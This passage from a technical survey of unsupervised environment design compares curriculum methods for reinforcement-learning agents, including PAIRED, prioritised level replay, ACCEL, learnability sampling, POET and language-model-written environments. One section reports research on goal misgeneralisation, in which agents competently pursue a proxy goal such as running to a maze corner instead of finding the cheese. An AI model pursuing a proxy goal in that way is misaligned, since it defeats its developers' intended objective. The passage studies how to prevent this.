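They also found a case where even exact regret is a poor reward for the generator. Suppose every level is solvable, the agent must complete a chain of N steps, and it earns a reward of 1 for finishing, however long it takes. The chance of finishing by random exploration shrinks exponentially with N, but the best possible return is always 1. Regret is therefore highest on the longest chain, and the generator makes its levels as long as it can. Without a bonus for speed, regret doesn't favour the easy levels that a beginner needs.

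The CoDE method compares the best agent in a population with the population's average, so no agent has a fixed role as antagonist. It also rewards the generator for adding elements to a level when the best agent succeeds and penalizes it for them when that agent fails. In tests on filling in web forms on five kinds of simulated website, CoDE's agents completed 92% to 98% of tasks and PAIRED's completed 6% to 20%. Much of the gain came from the direct reward for difficulty, which only works if the developer can measure difficulty. Dennis and colleagues had tried nearly the same population estimate in their mazes, without that reward, and found it worse than a fixed antagonist.

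The antagonist can also get too far ahead of the protagonist. In a car-racing simulator, Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED's generator exploited small differences between the two drivers. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) traced how this happens. Early tracks suited the antagonist, and the protagonist fell behind. The generator could then earn plenty of regret from very simple tracks, so the tracks became simpler. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. The estimated regret was high throughout, and in this case it was accurate, because the protagonist was far worse than it could have been. But the assumption that training on high-regret levels would fix the weakness was wrong.

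The generator in *CLUTR* (2022) works with a learned representation of the levels. The two drivers stayed closely matched even with PAIRED's regret reward, and CLUTR's protagonist did better than PAIRED's on all 20 test tracks.

### Training the generator

The generator also has a hard learning problem. It may place dozens of blocks before it receives any reward, and it can't tell which of them affected it. Both agents keep changing, so a design that earned a high reward earlier in training may later earn nothing. Mediratta and colleagues found that the generator often settled too early on a narrow range of designs, and in one set of maze experiments its mazes became emptier as training went on.

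They tried giving the generator and both agents a bonus for keeping their choices varied, and having the protagonist imitate the antagonist, which by construction can already solve the levels that earn the generator a reward. They also replaced the trained generator with a search that makes random edits to levels and favours those with the highest estimated regret. In a simulated walking task, this search beat the original PAIRED but not an existing editing method, and in mazes with up to 60 blocks it did worse than the variety bonus. The table shows how the bonus and the imitation affected average success rates on 12 test mazes, after training with 25 blocks.

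| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
| PAIRED with variety bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

Robust PLR replays random levels with high estimated regret instead of training a generator. The improved PAIRED performed about as well as Robust PLR, given the variation between the five runs. On the racing tracks, a version in which both agents imitated each other clearly beat Robust PLR. But mutual imitation was worse than one-way imitation in the 25-block mazes, and the variety bonus worked best by itself in mazes with up to 60 blocks. A developer would have to find the right combination for each new simulator.

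In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) still describe trained generators as generally weaker than replay. They argue that replay fails in large environments because random sampling rarely produces the levels that matter. In their example, few random mazes with a key and a locked door have the door blocking the only route to the goal, so in most of them the agent can ignore both the key and the door.

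Mead and colleagues' method, DEGen, builds the maze while the agent explores it, filling in each part just before it comes into view. The generator can therefore be rewarded for each part separately, and it doesn't build parts the agent never sees. DEGen also needs no antagonist. It estimates regret by comparing how well the agent did with the best outcome its own value estimates predicted along the way. They report that this combination matched or beat replay in small mazes and did much better in larger ones.

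Since an agent's own estimates can be too optimistic, an impossible level might appear to have high regret. DEGen therefore gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This rules out impossible levels, but it also rules out solvable levels that the agent can't solve yet. PAIRED could use those levels if its antagonist solved them.

### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. It may learn to run to the corner and ignore the cheese. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a *proxy goal* that coincided with the intended one during training.

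*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training for a high average return allows this and that minimising the worst regret does not. A level is *distinguishing* if an agent pursuing the proxy goal there can lose a substantial amount of the true reward. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average return may therefore produce this mouse. If most levels after deployment are distinguishing, the mouse will fail on most levels. The theorem shows that such a policy can be nearly optimal on average in training, but not how often training will find it.

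Under minimax regret, one maze with the cheese elsewhere is enough to rule out the corner-running mouse. The main theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole level. A single policy could then be optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε on any level, and so at most ε on average under any mixture of these levels. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound must include the regret that no policy can avoid. Having level D in the set would add 0.5 to the bound and make the guarantee much weaker.

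The experiments tested the idea in three grid worlds but did not use PAIRED itself. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and reaching the dish was the proxy goal. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had few keys, so collecting them all was a good strategy, but the test levels had far more keys than chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested every agent only on distinguishing levels.

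With random sampling, the agents learned the intended goal only when about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, or 1% in the dish world. The regret-based methods replayed random levels with high regret, and one of them also edited these levels to make new ones. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The editing method worked at every share tested in all three worlds when it had the exact regret, which the researchers computed with a program that solves each maze.

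Developers usually have no such program. The practical version used the agent's highest return so far on a level as an estimate of the best possible return. In the world of keys and chests, this made the editing method worse than random sampling. When chests are rare, an agent seldom gets a high return by chance, so the estimate was too low on the levels that mattered.

These methods can also fail when distinguishing levels are very rare. A method that replays random levels can't replay one it has never drawn, and the edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, the editing method prevented misgeneralisation even when the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

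This assumes that the reward is also correct on the rare levels. If the developer's reward function mistakenly rewards the mouse for reaching the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, running to the corner has no regret, so the generator gets no reward for proposing those levels.

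## Choosing levels in practice: replay, editing and learnability

PAIRED's generator learns slowly, and the learner it has to challenge keeps changing, so most later methods drop the trained generator. They draw levels at random, test the learner on each, and train it on the ones that look most useful. Jiang and colleagues found that agents trained this way on mazes for well under 250 million steps outperformed PAIRED's agents trained for 3 billion. They suggest that regret may depend on only a few features of a maze, in which case random sampling would produce high-regret mazes fairly often.

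### Prioritised level replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced the basic method, known as PLR. It works with any simulator that can recreate a level on request, for instance from a random seed. Each episode has three steps:

1. The program decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one.
2. The learner plays the level and trains on the result.
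3. The program scores the level by how far the outcome differed from the learner's own predictions.

The predictions come from the learner's *value function* V, a network that estimates the future return from each state. A large error suggests that the learner still has something to learn on that level.

To choose a level for replay, the program ranks all stored levels by score and weights each by 1/rank. With three levels, the probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%. It mixes this distribution with another that favours levels the learner hasn't played for a long time, because the learner has changed since those levels were scored.

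The first tests of PLR used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. PLR improved generalisation on 10 of the 16 games. Combined with an earlier method that alters the game's images, it raised test returns by more than 76% over standard training. These are average scores, though, and the original method doesn't guarantee worst-case performance.

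### Training on less data

PLR also trains on the new random levels, which makes its worst-case regret hard to guarantee. Suppose a fraction q of training uses replayed levels chosen for maximum regret, and the rest uses random ones. Jiang and colleagues proved that at equilibrium the learner's worst-case regret is within 2B(1 − q) of the smallest possible, where B is the range of possible returns. If returns run from 0 to 1 and q is 0.5, the bound allows an excess of 1, the full range of returns, so it guarantees nothing. Training on random levels can favor policies that do well on typical layouts but badly on rare ones.

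*Robust PLR* still plays new random levels, but only to score them. The learner trains only on replayed levels, so q is 1 and the excess disappears. The guarantee then matches PAIRED's and holds under similar conditions. The scores must equal true regret, the program must find the levels where regret is highest, and training must reach an equilibrium.

In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly, but the change still helped. In the car-racing simulator, robust PLR trained on half as much data as the original PLR, with half as many updates, and did better across 20 Formula 1 circuits. In the mazes, it beat both the original and random sampling after the same number of updates, but it needed about twice as much simulation to get there because it used half of the episodes only to score levels.

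### Editing instead of redrawing

Levels drawn at random can't build on high-scoring levels found earlier. ACCEL, which Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds an editing step to PLR. It takes a high-scoring level, makes a few random changes, lets the learner play the result, and stores the new level if it also scores well. If the original was near the limit of the learner's ability, the edited level is likely to be near it too. Levels can also become more complex as the learner improves. The search resembles van Hemert's evolution of hard routing problems, except that here the solver is also learning.

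Editing is particularly useful when most random levels are impossible. Mead and colleagues tested PLR and ACCEL on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, where a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. ACCEL could add or remove one box together with its target square, which changed the difficulty gradually. When both methods used the same scoring rule, agents trained with ACCEL succeeded in 51% of attempts at 20 human-designed levels, compared with 36% for PLR and 0% for agents trained on random levels.

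### Two stand-ins for regret

Robust PLR needs an estimate of regret. PLR's original score uses the absolute size of the prediction errors, so unexpected failures can raise it even on impossible levels. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with two other scores. Both use the learner's value estimates, and the first also uses the prediction error at each step t,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward, s_t is the state (or what the agent can observe of it) and γ discounts later rewards. *Positive value loss* averages the errors over an episode of length T, counting only the cases where things went better than predicted:

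PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k, 0).

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later errors. *Maximum Monte Carlo* compares the value estimates with R_max, the highest return the learner has ever achieved on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t)).

A simplified case shows how much these scores depend on V. Suppose every level ends in a return of 1 or 0, the learner succeeds with probability p, γ and λ are both 1, and V stays constant until the episode ends. If V is accurate, it equals p. A success then exceeds V by 1 − p and a failure counts as zero, so PVL averages p(1 − p). After the first success, MaxMC is 1 − p, which equals the regret.

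If the network can't distinguish levels and predicts 0.7 on all of them, PVL averages 0.3p, so it is highest on levels the learner has already mastered. MaxMC is 0.3 on every level the learner has ever solved, regardless of how often it now succeeds.

### What the replay buffers contained

Something like this seems to happen in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot with a distance sensor has to reach a goal without hitting anything. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) took the best agent trained there by PLR with MaxMC and tested the scores on 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, when it should have fallen, because regret on solvable win-or-lose levels falls as success rises. They also compared the scores with *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Learnability is highest, at 0.25,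 when the learner succeeds half the time. MaxMC showed no correlation with it. PVL showed a weak correlation, but was so noisy that mastered levels also received high scores. The researchers suspect that the robot sees too little of its surroundings to estimate values well.

The levels that the methods stored during training show the consequences. The figures are averages over training and over three runs.

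| Levels | Success rate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 69% | 0.01 |
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Chosen by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

PLR and ACCEL mostly stored levels that the learner could already solve, and these were hardly more learnable than random draws.

The last row describes *Sampling For Learnability* (SFL), which Rutherford and colleagues propose. At regular intervals, SFL runs the current learner on thousands of random levels, estimates p for each, and keeps those with the highest p(1 − p). The learner then trains on these levels, mixed with new random ones in some environments. The formula multiplies the chance of a success to learn from, p, by the room for improvement, 1 − p. The extra runs add little time on modern hardware because they happen in parallel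 and involve no training. In JaxNav, a full training run took about 46 minutes with SFL, compared with 42 for random sampling.

To compare the trained agents, each was run ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels, then run again on the levels where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first ten runs would not count against it. This measures robustness within the random distribution, but the test would almost certainly not include a level that turns up once in a million draws.

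With one robot, all the methods, including random sampling, had similar average success over the 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst ones. With four robots, PLR and ACCEL did not beat random sampling, and SFL beat them all. In mazes, most methods performed about equally on human-designed tests, and SFL again did better on the worst random levels. When the test mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60, the methods hardly differed. Random sampling was a strong baseline partly because the researchers had tuned the learning algorithm for random sampling in JaxNav and used the same settings for the other methods.

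Further tests suggest that the problem is with the proxies for regret, not regret itself. When SFL ranked levels by their true failure rate, 1 − p, and drew only solvable levels, agents did as well as when it ranked levels by learnability. Without the solvability check, they did badly because SFL chose impossible levels. Using learnability as the score in PLR and ACCEL also gave better results than using MaxMC.

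Like LILO's selection rule, however, learnability gives no weight to levels that the learner always fails, so it has no minimax guarantee. SFL will use such a level only if practice on other levels first raises the learner's success rate on it above zero.

### The coin flip again

Learnability doesn't solve the hidden coin flip problem described in the PAIRED section either. The table treats the learner's returns on the four levels as success rates.

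| Level | Learner's success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, mastered | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C, half learned | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| D, hidden coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Level D has the highest score, although practicing on it doesn't help the learner. As the learner masters level C, C's learnability falls toward zero while D's stays at 0.25.

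Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic levels, which excludes D. But a developer can bring the problem back by making each door position a separate level. Both levels are deterministic and look identical to the learner, so it succeeds half the time on each if it guesses. If it always opens the left door, its success rates become 1 and 0, and the learnability of both levels falls to zero. The program would stop proposing them, even though the learner's regret on the right-door level would be 1, twice what it was with guessing.

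### Regret stagnation and its remedy

Selection by regret has the opposite problem, since it can keep choosing levels where the learner can only guess, and may never move on to others. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes T-shaped mazes with a goal hidden at one end of the crossbar. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and choosing the wrong end gives −1, so guessing averages 0 and leaves a regret of 1 that no learner can reduce. Ordinary mazes in the same simulator give a reward of at most 0.9, so regret on them can't exceed 0.9 even if the agent never moves.

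A generator that maximises regret will end up proposing only the two T-mazes. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes and stands still everywhere else is then a valid minimax-regret policy, because its worst regret is 1, the lowest achievable. But it can't solve any ordinary maze.

The remedy is to solve a series of games:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and the levels that the generator uses against it.
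2. Freeze the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels.
3. Remove those levels and minimise the worst regret on the rest, changing the policy only in situations that haven't yet come up.
4. Repeat until no levels are left.

In the example, the first game settles how the agent guesses in T-mazes, and the agent learns to solve ordinary mazes in the next. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves regret on the removed levels unchanged and never raises the worst regret on the remaining ones. But because the agent's behavior in T-mazes is frozen, it has to make the same opening moves in any ordinary maze that begins exactly like a T-maze, even if other moves would work better there.

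The experiments tested an approximate version, ReMiDi, using exact regret so that estimation errors couldn't explain the results. In one game, the agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64, and on some levels it could see which one was correct. The stakes were ten times higher on levels where the answer was hidden. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on those levels. Its agents did as well as possible there, succeeding about once in 64 attempts, but they failed when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's agents did equally well when the answer was hidden and always pulled the correct lever when they could see it.

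In another test, the generator could choose between a walking task and a guessing task with large rewards and penalties. The table gives the average return on undisturbed walking for four simulated robots.

| Robot | Robust PLR | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

These effects are large because the researchers designed the tests to include regret that can't be reduced. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because inaccurate estimates of regret don't consistently select levels where it can't be reduced. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise on which levels. The researchers could compute this exactly in their test environments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

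### A new estimate of regret

PVL ignores runs that go worse than predicted, although these are common on difficult levels. DEGen's estimate of regret, which Mead and colleagues proposed in January 2026 under the name *maximised negative advantage* (MNA), counts them. Let W_m be the reward collected over the next m steps plus the value estimate for the state reached after them, with the usual discounting. The estimate over n steps is then

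(max over m from 0 to n of W_m) − W_n.

MNA measures how far the learner's prospects have fallen from their best point. The final score averages this over different values of n and over the whole episode. Suppose the value estimates during an episode are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, and the learner then fails and receives no reward. Measured from the first step to the end, MNA is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. PVL is zero (with γ and λ equal to 1) because the outcome was worse than predicted at every step.

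The table gives average success rates on human-designed levels over eight runs. In the second column, the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door.

| Method | Mazes | Mazes with key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
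| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

Random sampling matched or beat PLR and ACCEL with the two older scores in 4 of 12 comparisons, 3 of them in the mazes with keys. With MNA, PLR and ACCEL beat random sampling in every environment. SFL did too, though only barely in Sokoban. So random sampling remains competitive when the score is poor and agents can learn most of what the test requires from random levels. In Sokoban, where random levels were mostly impossible, random sampling failed completely.

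MNA isn't always the best score. In Sokoban, it reduced ACCEL's success rate from 51% to 21%. Mead and colleagues suggest that when most solvable random levels are already hard, a score that favours easier ones may work better.

DEGen builds mazes as the agent explores them. Its reward for each part is the share of the regret estimate that accumulates before it builds the next. A generator that built whole mazes in advance, also rewarded by MNA, produced agents that solved only 34% of ordinary mazes and 8% of those with keys. Trained on 17 by 17 mazes with keys, DEGen's agents did about as well as those from PLR with MNA (78% against 77%), but on 21 by 21 mazes they did much better (80% against 43%). Training took about 26 hours with DEGen and about 7 with PLR.

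### When the learner deteriorates

Well-chosen levels don't help if the network has lost its ability to learn from them. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues studied this problem in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), using Kinetix, a simulator that generates two-dimensional physics tasks from shapes, joints and thrusters. They trained agents for 2 billion steps on small, medium and large tasks, with five runs per setting.

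Agents trained with PLR earned higher returns than those trained with random sampling, but they showed signs of deterioration, generally worst on large tasks. Their networks' weights kept growing, their internal representations became less varied, and their value estimates got worse at ranking situations by the returns that followed. On large tasks, PVL stayed high for the replayed levels while the levels' learnability and the agents' success rate stayed low. This resembles regret stagnation, but the cause may instead be that networks in this condition can't learn levels that are learnable in principle.

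The researchers then made two changes to the learner and kept the same rule for choosing levels. *Weight clipping* limits the size of each weight in the value network after every update. *Categorical value prediction* has the network assign probabilities to 51 possible values instead of predicting a single number, which makes training less sensitive to large errors.

The two changes together raised success rates and returns under PLR, ACCEL and SFL. The paper shows the gains as learning curves and doesn't tabulate final scores. On large tasks, clipping alone did about as well as both changes. In longer runs on small tasks, the unmodified PLR learner's returns declined between 2 and 5 billion steps, while the stabilised learner's kept rising.

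Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't claim to have shown which symptom causes the decline. The mismatch between priority and learnability is also somewhat uncertain, because they treat PVL as PLR's replay priority but their listed default settings for PLR use MaxMC. The levels with high PVL may therefore not be the ones that PLR ranked highest.

Random sampling improved with the same two changes, so the deterioration isn't specific to adaptive curricula. But it can do more harm under PLR and ACCEL, because they also use the deteriorating value estimates to choose which levels the learner sees next.

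## POET and generation without a final goal

Replay and editing methods look for the levels that will most improve one learner. POET trains many learners at once, each on its own level, and has no final level or score to aim for. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a step toward *open-endedness*, meaning a process that keeps inventing new and harder problems along with their solutions, as biological evolution does.

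The POET experiments used a simulated two-legged walker that crosses a two-dimensional obstacle course. A small neural network controls the motors in its hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls, and it solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. A few numbers define each course: the heights of stumps and steps, the number of steps, the widths of gaps and the roughness of the ground. A random seed fixes the exact layout.

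### Pairs, mutations and transfers

POET starts with a single pair, a flat course and an untrained walker. It then runs a loop with five parts:

1. At regular intervals, POET copies courses on which the paired walker scores at least 200 and slightly changes their numbers. Each new course receives a copy of its parent's walker.
2. It tests that walker on the new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 or above 300. This *minimal criterion* rejects courses that are too hard or too easy for the current walkers.
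3. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, the average distance between a course's numbers and those of its five nearest neighbours among all past and present courses. The most novel ones join the population, and the oldest leave once it exceeds a limit, which was 20 in the main runs.
4. Every walker trains on its own course. The training method, *evolution strategies*, tries 512 random variations of the network's parameters and shifts the parameters toward those that scored well.
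5. At regular intervals, POET tries every walker on every other course, both unchanged and after one training step there. If the best visitor beats the resident walker, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

If a walker scores 310, 150 and 20 on three mutated copies of its course, only the second copy passes the minimal criterion, because the first is too easy and the third is too hard. An earlier method by Brant and Stanley admitted a maze only if an existing agent could solve it. POET also accepts courses that no walker can finish yet, so difficulty can rise faster. The criterion doesn't exclude every impossible course, though, because a walker might earn 150 points and then stop at a gap that no walker could jump.

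### How stumps improved walking on flat ground

In one run, the first walker learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. At iteration 400, its course produced a child with small stumps. Wang, Stanley and colleagues (2019), in *POET*, give the scores at each stage:

| Iteration | Flat course | Course with stumps |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 298, crouching | 207, crouching and often stumbling |
| 1,175 | 311, upright | 304, upright |
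| 2,300 | 349, upright and faster | – |

The crouching walker kept tripping on the stumps, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied the standing walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one and then adapted to the easier ground. When the researchers kept training the crouching walker on flat ground without transfers, it never stood up, and its score reached only 309. A curriculum that only moves from easy to hard would have missed the better solution for the flat course, because it came from practice on the harder one.

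### Whether simpler training could do the same

Wang and colleagues graded the courses against thresholds for stump height, gap width and roughness, set at 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in a standard hard version of the simulator. A *challenging* course meets one threshold, a *very challenging* course two and an *extremely challenging* course all three. Each of three POET runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores and solved courses at every grade.

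The researchers first trained new walkers directly on five courses that POET had solved. The best of five attempts on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6, far below 230. The walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of a difficult obstacle, because trying to cross it risked the 100-point penalty.

They next tried a hand-made curriculum that started on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step toward the target course. It had as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its line of ancestors. It often solved courses graded "challenging" but fell well short on the two harder grades.

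However, the researchers chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved, so only the curriculum had to reach a particular course. POET might never have come near a hard course picked in advance, and Wang and colleagues accept that it can't guarantee reaching a chosen target. The matched budget also left out the training on all the other branches, which POET needed to find the one that worked.

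Switching off transfer is a fairer test, because both versions then choose their own courses. Three runs without transfer solved no extremely challenging courses. This is good evidence that transferring walkers matters, at least in this simulator.

### Enhanced POET

The original novelty measure compared stump heights and gap widths, so it worked only for courses that such numbers could describe. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with a measure based on how the walkers rank on each course. The algorithm runs every current and archived walker on the course, caps very high and very low scores, and converts the scores to ranks spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

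Suppose three walkers A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground, which gives the list (0.5, 0, −0.5). A rougher course that produces the same order is at distance 0 from the flat one, however different it looks. On a course with stumps, C's high-stepping gait puts it first, followed by A and then B. The list becomes (0, −0.5, 0.5), which is about 1.22 from the first list. The measure can be computed without any description of stumps or gaps, but it only detects differences that change the order of the existing walkers.

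On the original courses, the new measure needed 82% more computation than the hand-designed one to reach the same variety and difficulty. A stricter transfer rule cut computation by about 20%. It required a visitor to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a training step. Visitors then replaced 22% of residents, down from 50%, so many of the original transfers had probably succeeded by luck.

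The new measure also allowed a more flexible way of generating terrain. A small neural network takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. At first it produces flat or sloping ground, but mutations add nodes and connections, so the terrain can become arbitrarily complex.

To measure progress, Wang and colleagues count the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved*, or ANNECS. A course counts if it was neither too hard nor too easy for all the walkers produced up to that point, and if some walker later solves it, which excludes impossible courses. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000.

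Wang and colleagues attribute the first plateau to the limited set of obstacles, and the later slowdown to harder courses that take longer to solve. The walker's network may be another limit. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, reran Enhanced POET with half as many active courses and found that growth in ANNECS slowed after about 13,000 iterations. ANNECS kept growing steadily in their own version, in which the walkers' networks could also grow. They ran each method only twice, because a single run took 50,000 to 200,000 processor-hours.

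### Specialists without a worst-case bound

Methods based on minimax regret aim for one agent with a worst-case guarantee, whereas POET produces a collection of walkers, each trained for its own course. When Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from one run on the first 80 courses solved in that run, no walker could handle most of them. Later walkers had limited success even on earlier courses. A developer would still have to choose a walker for each new course, and the method doesn't guarantee that any of them could cross it.

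A rising ANNECS count is not evidence of robustness either. Each course stays in the total once a walker has solved it, even if no current walker can cross it. The count records a growing supply of solved problems, which is what POET's designers want, but it does not measure how walkers would perform on the worst problem someone else might pose.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL and compared it with POET on walker courses. ACCEL trained a single walker, and a growing share of the levels it stored were extremely challenging. In one experiment it used less than 0.5% of POET's simulation steps. These results weaken the case that hard courses require a population of specialists like POET's.

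ACCEL's walker still failed on most extremely challenging courses. It solved 12% of randomly drawn ones, compared with 1% for PLR, and rarely succeeded on courses modelled on six that POET had solved. The last comparison favours POET because its walkers trained on one fixed layout per course, while ACCEL's walker faced a new layout each time. The paper concludes that POET's specialists may solve courses that ACCEL's generalist cannot, but at the risk of overfitting to them.

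### The case for having no goal

Jeff Clune, one of POET's designers, proposed *AI-generating algorithms* in 2019 as a route to general intelligence. Researchers would build a process that starts simply and produces an intelligent system by itself, instead of designing the system part by part. The main precedent is evolution, which is the only process known to have created general intelligence and did so without having it as a goal.

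Wang and colleagues also argue from the history of technology that a search that rewards only resemblance to a distant achievement will discard any *stepping stones* that don't resemble it. Microwave ovens, for example, came out of radar research, and nobody would have arrived at the electronic computer by building a faster abacus. In a 2020 article for Uber, also titled *Enhanced POET*, the same seven researchers point out that the training algorithm that solved POET's hard courses inside POET had failed on them by itself.

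Edward Hughes and colleagues went further in a 2024 position paper, arguing that open-endedness is essential for superhuman artificial intelligence. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Random noise would fail this test because studying earlier noise doesn't help anyone predict what comes next.

Evolution is an encouraging precedent but a poor guide to how much computation is needed, because it took billions of years in a world far richer than an obstacle course. Enhanced POET needed 750 processor cores for about 12 days, or 216,000 core-hours, to explore terrain for one simple walker. People also chose the simulator, the walker's body and the reward. Wang and colleagues expect even Enhanced POET to run out of crossable terrain eventually.

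Relevance is a bigger problem for a developer who needs a robust agent. POET selects courses that are new and moderately difficult for its current walkers, but neither property makes a course likely to occur in use. Wang and colleagues suggest generating driving tests that expose rare dangerous cases. POET might find some, but only if the simulator can represent the relevant hazards. Even then, its selection criteria would not favour those cases over equally novel situations that no driver will ever meet.

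### Environments written as code

Clune calls a generator *Darwin Complete* if it can produce any possible learning environment. Program code is an obvious candidate for the encoding, since a general-purpose programming language can describe any environment a computer can simulate. But most of these environments are useless, and even a generator limited to learnable tasks could produce endless trivial variations, such as moving a football goal by a few centimetres. *OMNI* (2023) therefore uses language models, which have learned human judgments from their training text, to pick tasks that are interesting as well as learnable. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

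*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) also has the language model write the environments. The model reads descriptions of similar tasks that agents have solved or failed, proposes a new task in words, and turns it into Python code for the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. In a second prompt, a language model rejects tasks that add little to the archive. An agent then trains on each accepted task, starting from the network that solved the most similar earlier task. If the agent fails, the language model can change the reward or simplify the world.

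In one run with a small wheeled robot, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6. After agents had crossed a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model combined the two in a new task, which an agent also learned. After an agent failed to push a box on a moving platform, the model left pushing out of later platform tasks.

Faldor and colleagues extended ANNECS by also requiring a language model to judge each task interesting. The full OMNI-EPIC system scored significantly higher on this measure than versions without the archive or without the prompts about interest. The advantage over the version without those prompts is partly a product of the measure, because the full system filters tasks by much the same judgment that the score uses. The success tests are also fallible. In a study with 50 participants, they agreed with people's judgments 72.7% of the time. Like POET, OMNI-EPIC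 trains specialists, and the paper offers no evidence that they generalise across tasks.

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, use code to train a single agent for a fixed target, Craftax, a game of gathering resources, making tools and fighting through dungeons. Their system, DiCode, picks a level that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variants the agent mostly fails. A language model reads the level's description and the agent's success rates, then writes a new variant. It can change the starting equipment, the creatures and rules such as how much damage an attack does. For instance, once the agent could make iron armour with resources and workstations nearby, the model wrote a level without that help. A fifth of the training takes place in the ordinary game.

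The table compares DiCode with the best of four other training methods on each measure, after 2 billion simulation steps. The test used 1,024 new game worlds.

| Measure | DiCode | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 48.55 | 41.59 |
| Makes iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Reaches the Gnomish Mines | 32% | 9% |
| Defeats a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeats a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |

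The return of 41.59 came from ordinary training with no curriculum. PLR and SFL did not beat it here, but they could only choose among map layouts, while DiCode could change the rules and give the agent a head start.

DiCode's advantage depended on that freedom and on feedback from the agent. When the model could set only the goal of each level, the return fell to 42.82. When it wrote whole levels without seeing the parent level or the agent's results, the return was 41.12, no better than ordinary training. Smaller language models also produced weaker curricula, with returns of 45.88 and 44.38.

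These are average results on worlds from the game's usual generator, so they show wider competence but don't bound the agent's worst-case performance. Mitsides and colleagues also acknowledge that selecting levels by learnability, as they do, could keep favoring levels whose outcome depends on chance. The language model can rearrange Craftax and change its rules, but it can't invent entirely new mechanics because all its levels run on the same game engine.

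## Language models that set their own problems

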